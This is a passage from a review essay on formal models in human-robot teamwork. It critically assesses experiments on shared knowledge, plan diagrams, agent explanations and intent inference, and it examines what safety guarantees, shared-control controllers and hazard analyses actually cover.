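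In Fawcett and Konidaris's simplest example, six cashiers work four-hour shifts with a half-hour break, and at least four lanes must always be open, a rule written as G 4 working. Three of the cashiers want their break after two hours. The software combines an automaton for each cashier with one for the rule and finds no acceptable run, which exposes the conflict. Fawcett and Konidaris give a schedule that passes, in which one of the three takes the break after three and a half hours instead. That break lasts until the end of the shift, so the cashier works three and a half hours without a rest and then goes home early. They offer their examples as illustrations and don't claim that the designs are optimal. A manager who wanted rested staff would have to add that to the formula, which requires only that four lanes stay open.

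### When the operator steps in

An operator may also want to overrule the assignment while the robots are working. Wang, Luo and colleagues, in *HECTOR*, describe a planner that uses nearly the same tree search as Chen and colleagues' and accepts four kinds of request during a mission:

- Add a new mission, by voice, text or template.
- Cancel a mission.
- Change a mission's deadline or priority.
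- Move particular robots to a particular mission.

The planner accounts for priorities in the score by weighting each mission's remaining steps. Doubling the rescue's weight improves the score of assignments that advance it. This doesn't guarantee that the rescue comes first, because an assignment that neglects it can still score better if that assignment finishes much sooner. An operator who wants the rescue done before anything else needs an order rule in the formula.

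HECTOR doesn't interrupt tasks that have already begun. If the operator cancels a mission, its unstarted tasks are dropped, but a team in the middle of a task carries on. Wang and colleagues defend this on grounds of safety and continuity, and it also prevents robots from driving back and forth as priorities change. Carrying on is surely right when a robot is lowering a heavy load, but it would be wrong when the operator wants to stop a robot because someone has walked into its path. A site would therefore need an emergency stop outside the planner.

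An operator's requests can contradict one another, for example if she demands that a task be finished immediately but also keeps the only capable robot away from it. No assignment can then satisfy all the hard constraints, so HECTOR warns her which type of constraint has failed and which missions or robots are involved. It replans only after she revises the requests. If she moves the wrong robot by mistake but a feasible plan remains, HECTOR has no conflict to report.

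In the simulated mission Wang and colleagues show, 80 robots completed 32 tasks and 482 subtasks in about three minutes while an operator made requests of all four kinds. The operator added two of the tasks during the run.

### Fitting the robot around the person

All these planners assign work and let people correct it. In *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning*, Merlo, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2026) instead let a person who shares a table with a robot arm take on whatever she likes and change her mind at any time. The robot picks something useful from what is left. The formal part, which uses no temporal logic, is a list of activities, each with its prerequisites, and a rule for choosing among them.

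For every activity, the software multiplies several costs, and the robot takes the activity with the lowest cost above zero:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Already done correctly, or not yet possible | 0 (ruled out) |
| Uses the object in the person's hand, or one that goes with it | 0 (ruled out for now) |
| Person did it incorrectly | 0.001 |
| Person asked the robot to do it | 0.01 |
| Person said she would do it | 100 |
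| Distance from the person's hand | Up to 1, lower for objects further away |

Suppose a wrench and a screwdriver both have to go into an open drawer. The screwdriver is half a metre from the person's hand, which gives it a distance cost of 1, and the wrench is a metre away, which gives it a cost of 0.5. The robot takes the wrench because its cost is lower. If the person says "put the screwdriver away for me", an LLM turns the request into a factor of 0.01, which cuts the screwdriver's cost to 0.01, and the robot takes the screwdriver instead.

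The robot also has to detect what she is doing. A camera tracks her hand and the objects, and the software calculates the mutual information between their movements, a measure of how much knowing one helps predict the other. If her hand is within 15 centimetres of the wrench and the two movements are related, she is probably handling it. Shannon entropy measures how unpredictable a signal is, so when the entropy of the distance between the wrench and the drawer falls, the wrench is probably coming to rest there. The software compares the sequence with a demonstration to identify which activity she has finished and check whether she did it properly. In a pilot test with one expert, she put a puzzle piece in the wrong place, and the robot moved it to the right one.

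Fourteen people then assembled two figures from 14 puzzle pieces, in random order once with this freedom and once with a system that told both them and the robot what to do. In the free version, they rated the robot as clearer and more predictable, and felt less forced into particular actions. They also finished sooner and spent less time idle. Overall workload was similar, but frustration was significantly lower. One participant preferred being assigned tasks and trusted the system to optimise the work even without understanding its choices.

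The two versions differed in more than choice of role, since only the free version let people make spoken requests. Part of the time saved also comes from the design of the assigned version, where the robot set the pace and had to complete a fixed number of actions. The study also didn't test the entropy method, because tracking 14 pieces was too slow and the experimenter instead watched each participant and entered their activities by hand. The study supports giving people a choice of role when the robot knows what they are doing, but it doesn't show how well the robot can work that out on its own.

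The cost rule can also lead the robot to act against what a person wants. If she has reserved the last piece for herself, its factor of 100 gives it a high cost. But if every other activity has a cost of zero, that piece still has the lowest cost above zero, so the robot will take it. A designer could prevent this by forbidding the robot to place the piece, but then it might stay unplaced if she walks away. The software also compares her work with a recorded demonstration, so it treats a deliberate improvement as a mistake and the robot will promptly undo it.

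## Do people and agents work better with explicit models?

The volunteers who supervised a robot swarm planned better with software built on temporal logic, but they did not try the same software without the logic. To measure what an explicit model adds, researchers have to compare teams that differ only in that model. A few experiments with human team members come close, but most varied who had access to the model's contents rather than whether the team had a model.

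### Two robots with one memory

In *Toward Genuine Robot Teammates*, Gervits, Thurston and colleagues (2020) tested whether a team performs better when its robots share their knowledge. Each participant stood in a virtual-reality room and played an astronaut orbiting Mars. Once a minute, a rover announced the position of a rock or radiation zone, which the participant marked on a map. Meanwhile, fuel tubes kept breaking in the ship's three wings. The participant had to switch off each damaged tube, have one of two simulated robots repair it, and switch it back on. The robots looked for damage on their own, but carried out any spoken order they could.

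The robots' software stored logical statements about what each robot could do, where it was, what its goal was and who was in command. In one condition, both robots shared a knowledge base. In the other, each had its own and received information about what the other robot was doing only if the participant provided it. Participants were free to do so but generally didn't.

When a robot finished in one wing, its program sent it to the next wing without a robot in it, a move that took about 30 seconds. With separate knowledge bases, each robot's record of the other's position was usually out of date, so both robots were more likely to end up in the same wing while tubes elsewhere went unrepaired.

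Gervits and colleagues recruited 36 people and analysed data from 26, with 13 in each condition. The last column below gives the effect size, measured as the share of variation between participants that the condition accounts for.

| Measure | Separate knowledge | Shared knowledge | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score (map accuracy × minutes) | 5.60 | 9.51 | 30% |
| Time the team kept going | 516 s | 689 s | 31% |
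| Map accuracy | 63% | 81% | 20% |
| Damaged tubes repaired | 35% | 54% | 35% |
| Average time to repair a tube | 160 s | 138 s | 9%, not significant |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 4.24 | 4.12 | 1%, not significant |
| Team workload | 4.24 | 4.60 | 6%, not significant |
| Situation awareness | 5.73 | 5.59 | under 1%, not significant |

These large improvements in performance don't seem to come from one group being better at talking to robots, since the robots correctly interpreted about half of the instructions in both groups. Gervits and colleagues had predicted that workload would stay the same, because they expected people to put any effort they saved into the main task. But with 13 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change in workload.

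The exclusions are a weakness. Gervits and colleagues dropped two people because of technical faults and eight for failing to follow instructions, which they defined as finishing within a minute of the shortest possible time or scoring zero on the map. Those are also the worst results on two of the study's main measures. They don't report how many people they dropped from each group, so it is hard to tell whether the exclusions inflated the benefit or hid some of it.

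The robots also had no model of what the participant wanted. According to a footnote, their knowledge base leaves out the human's knowledge and goals. The robots treated her as a superior whose orders they had to accept. The experiment therefore tested shared information between robots more than intent modelling. It didn't test safety either, because the researchers didn't measure exposure or any other harm, even though the story involved radioactive fuel.

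### Showing people the plan

Evertsz and Thangarajah tested their team diagrams on people playing the strategy game StarCraft. Each of 16 participants, all with a computer science background, controlled one of four marines escorting a messenger past ambushes, while software controlled the other three. The marines formed a screen around the messenger, and the participant guarded the west side. When enemies attacked from the east, the north marine was supposed to go and help while the participant moved north-west to fill the gap.

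During the game, eight people saw a diagram of the current plan with each marine's name beside its task. Before playing, they had learned the notation and passed a test on it. The other eight had only a written briefing. Evertsz and Thangarajah recorded whether people acted correctly at seven checkpoints, and restarted the game after the point of failure if the messenger died.

| Checkpoint | With diagrams | Without |
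|---|---|---|
| Keep formation | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Don't run east to join the fight | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Move north-west to fill the gap | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Fight the attacker from the north | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Return to formation | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Fight while moving east with the team | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Fight the attacker from the south-east | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The paper reports no statistical test, but chance is a poor explanation for these gaps. If the diagrams made no difference, a split as uneven as seven to none would occur about once in 700 experiments. However, the rows are not independent. For example, people who lost sight of the team were then too far away to meet the attacker from the south-east.

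Some of these differences are unsurprising, because only the group with diagrams was told to move north-west. A text message with the same order might have worked just as well. The results are more interesting for the two instructions that both groups received in the written briefing, which were to take responsibility for the west flank and to keep the team in view. Six of the eight people without diagrams still ran east, and none of them kept up with the team later.

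Those who ran east told the researchers that they remembered the instruction but mistook the attack for a surprise that made the old strategy useless. Evertsz and Thangarajah think the diagram prevented this mistake because seeing it on the screen showed people that the plan was still current. The same effect could be dangerous when the plan is out of date. If an industrial site's software hadn't registered a gas leak, a live diagram could lead a technician to stay at her post. Every plan in the StarCraft experiment was correct, so the experiment didn't test how people would respond to a wrong one. The researchers also didn't measure workload or safety.

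### Agents that explain their requests

Team members can also learn about one another by exchanging tasks. In *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That, Dave*, Schadd, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2022) designed agents that ask a more skilled teammate to take over a task. An agent accepts such a request if it is idle. Otherwise, it declines if the sender is more skilled, the task is too far away or its own workload is much heavier than the sender's.

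In a pilot study, teams of five software agents searched a simulated ship for fires, leaks and broken equipment. When the agents exchanged jobs based on skill, the average time for an easy search fell from 2,742 to 1,468 time units, and for a difficult one from 3,453 to 1,982. Agents that also considered distance and workload were slower than those that considered only skill, at 1,596 and 2,289. Schadd and colleagues suspect that they chose poor limits for refusing jobs. All the agents had accurate information about one another's skills, which a person joining the team would lack.

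The main experiment tested whether explanations help people gain that knowledge. Schadd and colleagues recruited 44 participants and excluded eight because of technical problems. The other 36 worked with two agents on the ship search and on a simulated rescue from collapsed buildings. The agents gave reasons for their requests and replies in only one of the two tasks. They could exchange jobs with or without explanations, so the experiment doesn't show whether exchanging jobs helps teams with human members.

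After working with agents that explained themselves, people were better at predicting when an agent would make, accept or refuse a request. They averaged 0.74, where 1 means every answer was correct, compared with 0.59 without explanations, a difference of a little over half a standard deviation (p = 0.03). They also gave more valid reasons for exchanging jobs, 7.67 per person compared with 4.67. But they were not significantly better at choosing the best agent for a job or the best job for an agent. People seem to have learned more from the explanations about the agents' rules for exchanging jobs than about the agents' skills.

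People who got no explanations made worse predictions but were not significantly less certain of them. On a real site, a technician might confidently expect a robot to take over a job it is programmed to refuse.

According to the paper's abstract, better understanding didn't lead to better team performance. The evidence for this is thin, because the results include no objective score such as completion time. Participants' ratings of how fluently the team worked showed no effect. The findings on mental effort, which fell from 11.59 to 10.96 on a 20-point scale, are contradictory. The researchers describe the reduction as not statistically significant in the text but report p = 0.012 in the results table. Both simulations included casualties, but the researchers reported no measure of safety.

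### More trust, same score

Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian (2023), in *Trusting Artificial Agents*, expected people to perform better if they could see what an agent intended to do. They tested this in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and try to serve as many dishes as possible. Sixty people each played 50 rounds of 50 seconds with a cook controlled by a planning algorithm. Half saw information about that cook's intentions at three levels: its longer-term goal, its next step and its movements.

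People who saw the intentions trusted the agent more (p = 0.028) and thought it contributed more to the team (p = 0.019). They also rated the teamwork as slightly more fluent, though the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056). Seeing the intentions had no effect on their sense of a working alliance with the agent. Their scores did not improve either, and the average was slightly lower, though not significantly (p = 0.37).

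Le Guillou and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Their further analysis suggests that working alone was more efficient than coordinating with this particular agent, since teams scored higher when the human did more and lower when the human gave the agent more credit. Seeing the agent's intentions made people press fewer keys, perhaps because they wasted less movement, but they performed about as many useful actions, such as fetching an onion or serving a dish.

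The display raised people's trust in the agent even though the agent was equally capable in both groups, so trust can be a misleading measure of how well a team works. The added trust might be useful if people had trusted the agent too little to begin with, but it could be harmful if an operator stops checking an unreliable robot. The experiment didn't measure workload or safety, or test whether people noticed the agent's mistakes.

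### Was it the logic?

All four experiments used software with some kind of explicit model, and the software used that model in both conditions.

| Experiment | What differed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Gervits and colleagues | One shared knowledge base or two separate ones | Logical statements and rules for acting |
| Evertsz and Thangarajah | Live diagrams, and training in how to read them | The software marines' plan |
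| Schadd and colleagues | Reasons for requests and replies | Rules for exchanging jobs |
| Le Guillou and colleagues | A display of the agent's intentions | The planning algorithm |

The experiments therefore support sharing information at the right time, but they don't show that the information has to come from a logic-based model. The astronauts' robots might have done just as well with an ordinary database of locations and repairs. Gervits and colleagues compare their system to a blackboard architecture, in which separate programs post information to a common store.

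An explicit model makes some kinds of sharing easier. When a robot declines a job because the other robot is more skilled, its program can report the exact comparison behind the decision. A neural network's choice is harder to explain because its calculation may contain no step that matches a reason a person would recognise. But learned software can have an explicit structure too. Le Guillou and colleagues suggest that agents trained to make decisions at several levels could also display their intentions, since one level chooses a goal and another carries it out.

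### A coach that learns what people intend

*Socratic* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a software coach that watches a team, estimates what each member intends to do and interrupts when their intentions are incompatible. In one test task, Movers, a person and a simulated robot carry three boxes to a truck. Each box needs both of them, but they can't communicate and can see only part of the area, so they may head for different boxes. In the other task, Flood, they control a police car and a fire engine and have to rescue seven people. They must work together to reach some of the victims but can save time by splitting up for the others.

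The researchers listed the possible intentions themselves, such as "go to box 1" or "go to City Hall". To learn how people with each intention behave, they recorded 40 participants doing the tasks and asked them to mark where they were heading. The coach combines this learned model with the team's recent actions to infer each member's current intention, and then makes a calculation:

1. It estimates the team's final score if the members keep their present intentions.
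2. It estimates the score if they adopt the best combination of intentions.
3. It subtracts the first score from the second to find the benefit of interrupting.
4. If the benefit is greater than the cost of an interruption plus a safety margin, it pauses the task and recommends the better plan.

In Movers, the coach steps in only when the benefit exceeds 6 points, which is the 1-point penalty for interrupting plus a margin of 5. If the team is heading for 80 points but could get 88, the benefit is 8, so the coach steps in. If the team is already heading for 84, the coach doesn't step in because the benefit is only 4. The person can reject the advice.

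Seo and colleagues then compared 30 people who had the coach with 30 who didn't.

| Task | Score without coach | Score with coach | Average interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movers | 78.6 | 90.8 | 3.9 |
| Flood (people rescued, out of 7) | 5.3 | 6.1 | 2.3 |

The scores include a penalty for interruptions, which Seo and colleagues set to zero in Flood. The differences are about 0.7 standard deviations in Movers and 0.5 in Flood, but their statistical significance is less clear. If the published spreads describe 30 people per group, an ordinary t-test gives p-values of about 0.007 for Movers and 0.06 for Flood, while the paper reports values below 0.001 and 0.01. The analysis may have treated each person's three test rounds as independent results, although rounds played by the same person tend to be similar.

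The coach didn't significantly change how people rated the robot, how fluently they thought the team worked or whether they thought it improved. People who had the coach generally found it useful. They found it more useful in Movers than in Flood, where one participant complained that a late suggestion had wasted a few moves.

The coach could also see the whole area, which the players couldn't, and its recommendations passed on some of that knowledge. This advantage has nothing to do with inferring intentions. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed another coach with the same view but no model of intent. They also didn't compare Socratic with a logic-based coach. They mention one, TARS, which plans its interventions with a logic of knowledge and belief, but say it hadn't been tested with human teams.

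Seo and colleagues hope that such coaches will eventually reduce errors in surgery. Their experiment took place entirely in a web browser and didn't measure safety. The people rescued in Flood counted as points in a game. The questionnaire didn't include a workload rating.

### Learned agents with readable subtasks

The clearest test of explicit structure comes from learned agents in Overcooked. *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (Aroca-Ouellette, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into a manager and a worker. The manager chooses a subtask that a person would recognise, such as "place onion in pot" or "serve soup", and the worker chooses the movements that complete it. People wrote the list of subtasks, but the agent learns by trial and error how to choose and complete them.

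Each of these agents had a counterpart without the two levels. One pair trained with an imitation of human players, and the other with a varied set of software partners. All the agents trained for 48 hours on the same type of processor. The researchers analysed results from 47 people who played with the first pair and 24 who played with the second. Each person played with both agents in a pair, in five kitchens, without being told how the agents worked.

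The agents with subtasks scored at least 18 per cent more with people than their counterparts did. The gains were statistically significant in three of the five kitchens. In the other two, the ordinary agents were already closer to the best score that pairs of humans had reached. People also rated the agents with subtasks as more understandable, intelligent and cooperative, and preferred them in 58 per cent of comparisons for the first pair of agents and 65 per cent for the second. The p-values for these preferences are too small, because the test counted each choice twice, as a win for one agent and a loss for the other.

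Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues attribute the improvement to people and agents sharing a way of dividing up the task. That may be part of it, but the agents with subtasks also scored 18 to 48 per cent more with software partners, including one that acted at random and so couldn't benefit from understanding its teammate. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the agents being better at the game. The researchers had given them extra help in training, including small rewards for using well-placed counters and a filter that removed impossible subtasks.

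The structure helped most when the kitchens changed. After the researchers swapped two tiles in each layout, the ordinary agents' average scores fell to about 10, while the agents with subtasks scored 112 and 127. Each agent played this test with a copy of itself, so the scores aren't direct evidence of how well the agents work with people. None of the experiments measured workload or safety, but the researchers warn that people might trust such agents too much, since the manager and worker are both still neural networks.

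### Written rules and learned partners

Researchers have compared rule-based and learned teammates more directly in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and give one another limited hints. In a 2021 experiment, people preferred a rule-based partner to a learned one. That result is now mainly of historical interest because it depended on the learned agents available at the time.

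*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) describes a later experiment with 241 people. Each played four games with one agent and four with another, without knowing what kind of agents they were. Some of the highest teamwork ratings went to agents trained by off-belief learning, a method that discourages software partners from developing private conventions. The study also found that agents that score well with other software aren't necessarily the ones people prefer. A fair comparison of rule-based and learned agents therefore has to specify the type of learned agent and include human players.

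*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) presents questionnaires on how cooperative a partner seems and how much the pair feels like a team. To develop them, 94 people each played two rounds of a card game with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned one. The learned agent had trained by playing with the rule-based one and may have picked up some of its habits, so the two were not fully independent. Neither agent used a formal model of a person's intent, and physical safety can't be measured in a card game.

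Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, combine written rules with learning. An LLM writes a program for playing Overcooked as two trees of if–then rules. One tree predicts what the partner will do next, and the other uses that prediction to choose the agent's action. For example, if the rules predict that the partner will serve the finished soup, the agent can start preparing onions for the next one. After each practice game, the LLM looks for a rule that caused trouble and rewrites it. A person can read the finished program, which plays without the LLM.

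With software partners, this program earned more than every learned or LLM-based rival in eight of ten combinations of kitchen and player position. Its average reward was 35 per cent above the rivals' average. The trial with human partners compared only three versions of the program:

- the full version;
- a version whose rules for acting ignored the prediction during play;
- a version with no prediction at all.

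The full version had the highest average reward in all five kitchens, and most of the differences were statistically significant. This is better evidence for explicit intent modelling than the astronaut experiment, because all three versions used readable rules and differed in how they handled the partner's next action. But with software partners, the version that ignored the prediction during play did best in six of the ten combinations. Zhang and colleagues suggest that predictions are less useful when a partner's behaviour is hard to interpret.

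The human trial left out the competing learned and LLM-based methods, so it can't show whether people do better with readable rules than with a neural network. It also measured only reward, which depends on the number of soups delivered, so it provides no evidence about safety.

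## What evidence is there that people are safer?

Safety engineers usually start with a rule, such as a minimum distance between people and robots, and try to prove that a robot will follow it. Someone can still get hurt even if the proof is correct, because it depends on assumptions about how people behave, which may be wrong.

### What a guarantee covers

A formal safety guarantee is conditional: if the assumptions about the people and the surroundings hold, the robot keeps the rule. Suppose Robot A must come to a stop before anyone gets within a metre of it:

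G(crew_distance < 1 → stopped)

Robot A drives at 1 metre per second and starts to brake when its scanner detects someone 3 metres away. Braking takes one second, and the robot rolls another half a metre in that time. The engineer assumes that nobody approaches faster than 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walk. In the worst case, the technician walks straight towards the robot and covers 1.5 metres while it brakes, which leaves a gap of

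3 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 1 metre

By then the robot has stopped, so it keeps the rule.

A colleague falls, and the technician runs to help at 3 metres per second, with Robot A in her way. About half a second after the scanner detects her, she is within a metre of the robot, which is still moving at nearly half a metre per second. If neither swerves, they collide 0.3 seconds later. The proof is still valid, since it covered only people who walk. The robot also satisfies the conditional specification, because the assumption has failed.

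The engineer could assume a speed of 3 metres per second instead. Robot A would then have to brake whenever someone came within 4.5 metres, and on a busy site it might never reach the tank. Tumova and colleagues describe the same dilemma for underwater vehicles in a current. If engineers overestimate the current, there may be no feasible plan, and if they underestimate it, the vehicle may fail catastrophically.

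One approach is to calculate the strongest disturbance under which the vehicle can still satisfy its formula, then let people decide whether to send it out. For Robot A, the equivalent limit is a person moving at 1.5 metres per second. A site manager may not be able to follow the proof, but she probably knows whether anyone on her site ever runs, which would exceed that limit.

### Four models of a person

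Planning methods differ in how they represent the people around a robot. Tumova and colleagues mention several approaches, which would treat the technician like this:

| She is modelled as | Assumption | Possible guarantee | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disturbance | Her movements stay within known bounds | The robot keeps the rule for every movement within the bounds | She moves faster than the bounds allow |
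| An adversary | She may do anything in the model, at the worst moment | The robot keeps the rule whatever she does | No plan exists, or the robot hardly moves |
| A partner | She shares the goal and does her part | The team finishes the job if she does | She makes a mistake or wants something else |
| An uncertain agent | Each of her actions has a known probability | The robot keeps the rule with, say, 99.9% probability | The probabilities are wrong |

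For both disturbances and adversaries, the engineer wants a controller that works for every behaviour in the model, including the worst. With an adversary, planning becomes a game, and the software searches for a strategy that wins against every possible reply. Modelling the technician as an adversary, even if she isn't hostile, also protects her from her own mistakes, but it may stop the robot from doing anything useful near her.

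A robot with a partner model can do more, because it can plan on the technician opening a gate or holding a part. Askarpour (2020) reviews formal models of people in *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics* and criticises one model of collaboration for assuming that the person does everything correctly.

Probabilities avoid both extremes, but a robot with a 99.9 per cent chance of keeping the rule in each shift will break it about once a year on a site with three shifts a day. The estimates also need suitable data. Askarpour points out that phone and GPS records may show someone crossing a workspace but not handing an object to a robot's gripper, when many injuries could happen.

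Askarpour also notes that using probabilities could save money, since a company might leave out an expensive protection against something people almost never do. But if people do it more often than estimated, workers face a higher risk than expected without that protection.

### Sharing the controls

People also affect safety by steering robots themselves. Guo, Andersson and Dimarogonas (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Mixed-Initiative Control under Temporal Tasks*, designed a controller that lets an operator take the joystick at any time but reduces her influence near a forbidden state. The robot's velocity is

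u = u_r + κ × u_h

where u_r is the planner's command, u_h is the operator's command and κ is a number between 0 and 1. The controller calculates κ from the distance d to the nearest forbidden region:

κ = ρ(d − s) / (ρ(d − s) + ρ(ε + s − d))

Here s is a safety distance, ε is the width of a buffer beyond it, and ρ(x) is e^(−1/x) when x is positive and 0 otherwise. With both s and ε set to 1 metre, the operator's share changes like this:

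| Distance to forbidden region | κ |
|---|---|
| 2 m or more | 1 |
| 1.75 m | 0.94 |
| 1.5 m | 0.5 |
| 1.25 m | 0.06 |
| 1 m or less | 0 |

The task formula has hard rules, which the robot must never break, and soft rules, which it should follow if it can. A state is forbidden if no path from it satisfies the hard rules, so dead ends are forbidden as well as dangerous places. For example, if a hard rule requires regular visits to a charging station, a ramp that the robot can't climb back up to reach the station is forbidden even if the ramp is safe.

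Guo and colleagues prove that the robot stays out of forbidden regions. At the boundary κ is 0, so the operator's command has no effect, and they assume that the planner's command there points straight back into the permitted area, so the robot can't cross. They also assume, for simplicity, that the robot changes velocity instantly, so a heavy robot would need a safety distance long enough to brake in. The proof doesn't rule out a person walking up to the robot.

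In a simulated office, the operator drove a robot towards a forbidden room for 100 seconds. Her share of control fell towards zero and the robot carried on with its plan. Earlier, she had driven it through a corridor that a soft rule told it to avoid. The controller allowed this, and the software treated her detour as evidence of her preferences and reduced the rule's weight from 30 to about 16. That inference is reasonable for a routine detour, but perhaps not for one made in an emergency.

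κ scales the operator's whole command, whatever its direction. A metre from the forbidden region, she can't steer the robot away from it either, and has to rely on the planner to do so. Control barrier functions, which Tumova and colleagues describe, can be more selective. They limit how fast a robot may approach the edge of the safe area, and the software can choose the permitted command closest to the one requested. An operator could then still drive the robot sideways or backwards.

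### When the forbidden region is wrong

Suppose a site manager wants robots to stay out of the loading bay while the crane is running. The rule should be

G(crane_on → not in_bay)

but the engineer writes

G(not in_bay)

Robot A later stops in the crew's only exit, with the loading bay 2 metres behind it. A fire starts while the crane is off. The robot has to move back 1.5 metres into empty space to clear the doorway, so the operator uses the joystick to command full speed in reverse. The robot responds normally at first, but her command has only half its effect after half a metre and almost none after three-quarters. The robot can't move back more than a metre, so it still blocks the exit.

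The controller has done what its designers proved it would do. It cannot distinguish a careless command from a correct one, because both move the robot towards a region that the formula forbids. Guo and colleagues tested an operator heading for a room that was meant to be off limits, so their results don't show how often a wrong rule would block a good decision.

An emergency stop wouldn't help here, because the robot has already stopped in the wrong place. The operator needs to be able to override the rule. Mavridou and colleagues' taxonomy includes such overrides among the requirements that keep ultimate authority with people. But an override can also cause accidents. In *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems* (2022), the researchers deliberately built flaws into a test system, including a button that lets a worker switch off a safeguard. Pressing it could lead to a collision.

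As a compromise, a designer could let the operator suspend one named rule for a minute, with a clear warning that the guarantee no longer applies. The designer could also make a rule soft when unsure of it, because Guo and colleagues' controller resists the operator only near states that break the hard rules. Having someone check the rule before the fire is better than either remedy.

### One person among three robots

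*Reactive and human-in-the-loop planning and control of multi-robot systems* (Yu, Fedeli and Dimarogonas, 2023) extended the controller to several robots and tested it on hardware. Three wheeled robots patrolled a 5 by 6 metre space. After a minute, a person began walking among them while steering one with a joystick, and sometimes tried to drive it towards themselves. The researchers report that the controller prevented this and kept the robots safe. They describe a single demonstration and give no count of violations or closest distance.

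The robots had a top speed of 0.35 metres per second and could detect obstacles only within 0.8 metres. Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second would cover that distance in about half a second, and a robot could retreat less than 20 centimetres in that time. The demonstration therefore doesn't show that the robots could avoid a person walking briskly towards them.

The new formula for κ also weakens the original proof. It averages one factor for obstacles and another for "trap states", from which the robot can no longer complete its task. The average is zero only if both factors are zero. Yu and colleagues let the designer choose the weights. If these are equal and the robot is right beside a person but far from any trap state, κ would be about 0.5, so the operator would keep half her influence. Using the smaller of the two factors instead would preserve the property the original proof relied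 on.

### Looking for hazards before work begins

Engineers can also search for dangerous mistakes before anyone enters the workspace. In many hazard analyses, experts use diagrams as a guide but have to think of the hazards themselves. Formal analysis automates part of this search. *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (2021) describes SAFER-HRC as the main formal method for industrial human–robot work. SAFER-HRC uses a temporal language called TRIO and a program that checks whether any behaviour in the model violates a safety requirement. Askarpour and colleagues added human errors to this kind of analysis by writing them in temporal logic.

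Suppose the technician opens the drain valve and should then step out of Robot A's path within five seconds and stay out. A timer starts the robot ten seconds after the valve opens. The safety rule is

G(robot_moving → path_clear)

If the technician follows instructions, the robot never breaks the rule. The engineer then adds possible errors to the model, and the program looks for a run that violates it:

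| Error | Run that violates the rule |
|---|---|
| Acting late | She steps out after 12 seconds, when the robot is already moving |
| Leaving out a step | She stays at the valve |
| Adding a step | She steps out, then returns for a wrench after 11 seconds |

Replacing the timer with a sensor that confirms the path is clear fixes the first two cases, but it doesn't fix the third unless the sensor keeps checking after the robot starts. Even then, the robot needs time to brake. *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems* includes such a delay among its planted flaws. It searches a formal model for dangerous sequences of events, then uses a simulator, which can represent speeds and distances in more detail.

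The analysis can find only errors that the model allows. Askarpour says that a completely realistic model of a person may not be a reasonable goal, since nobody can foresee everything people might do. SOAR, a model borrowed from psychology, performs only one operation at a time, so it can't represent someone who signals to a robot while walking towards it. In the review's summary of existing work, only a temporal-logic model by Askarpour's own group is marked as able to model errors, formally defined and suited to human–robot collaboration. Askarpour made that assessment in 2020, and the review gives no figures for accidents prevented.

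When a model is too large to check exhaustively, engineers can estimate how often a rule holds by simulating many random runs and calculating the share that satisfy it. Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues (2020) do this in *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, using a model that includes aspects of human physiology. By a standard statistical bound, about 18,400 runs are enough to estimate the share to within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence. That margin covers only random sampling error. If the simulated people walk more slowly than real ones, more runs will not correct the resulting error.

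*Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (Gleirscher and Calinescu, 2020) describes a tool that generates safety controllers from a risk analysis and formally verifies them. The controllers can detect a hazard, move the work into a safe state and, in some circumstances, resume the original task. Being able to resume matters because workers may be tempted to bypass a safeguard that keeps halting production.

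### Asking what the model leaves out

Red teaming means having one group look for weaknesses in another group's plan. Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning*, apply it to the models that robots plan with. Each round has three stages:

1. Software lists the changes that the model permits, such as "the robot opens the airlock while an astronaut is inside". The team corrects the model where necessary.
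2. The software lists what each action requires and is expected to achieve. The team considers what would happen if one of these assumptions failed.
3. A scripted chatbot asks broader questions, for instance whether independent sources list failures that the team has missed.

In the experiment, ChatGPT suggested all the new states and actions, and one researcher narrowed these to between two and five at each stage. After five rounds, the researchers converted the models into a standard planning language and gave a planner 50 tasks in each of eight settings. They took the things that could go wrong from outside documents.

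The planner solved 350 of the 400 tasks. It solved all 50 in household repairs but only 32 in a scenario based on a film about a nuclear attack. More rounds helped, although in a test with a Mars mission the gains levelled off after about six. These results are for plans on a computer, where a solved task means that the planner found a way to reach the goal despite the failures included in the model. They don't account for hazards that everyone had overlooked.

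Sheetz and colleagues also ran 12 trials with physical robots. In one, a robot abandoned its task when a person playing an astronaut entered the workspace, and in another, a humanoid robot slowed down while someone walked past.

| Setting | Trials | Robot dealt with the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar habitat | 7 | 7 |
| Household | 5 | 3 |

Both failures happened because the robot didn't detect the hazard. It relied partly on colour, and the lighting had changed how the colours looked.

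Twelve trials are too few to estimate the success rate reliably. If the trials were independent, 10 successes out of 12 would be compatible with a true rate from about 52 to 98 per cent. Even the perfect score in the lunar habitat doesn't rule out a failure rate of one in three. The researchers didn't test the same robots without red teaming, and the robots chose their responses with a statistical model instead of logical rules. The trials therefore provide little evidence about whether formal logic made the robots safer.

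### Checking plans while the robot works

Choi and colleagues' feasibility filter checks a formula before a mission begins. RoboGuard, a system by Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, checks plans during the mission, when an LLM may propose something dangerous. It works in two stages:

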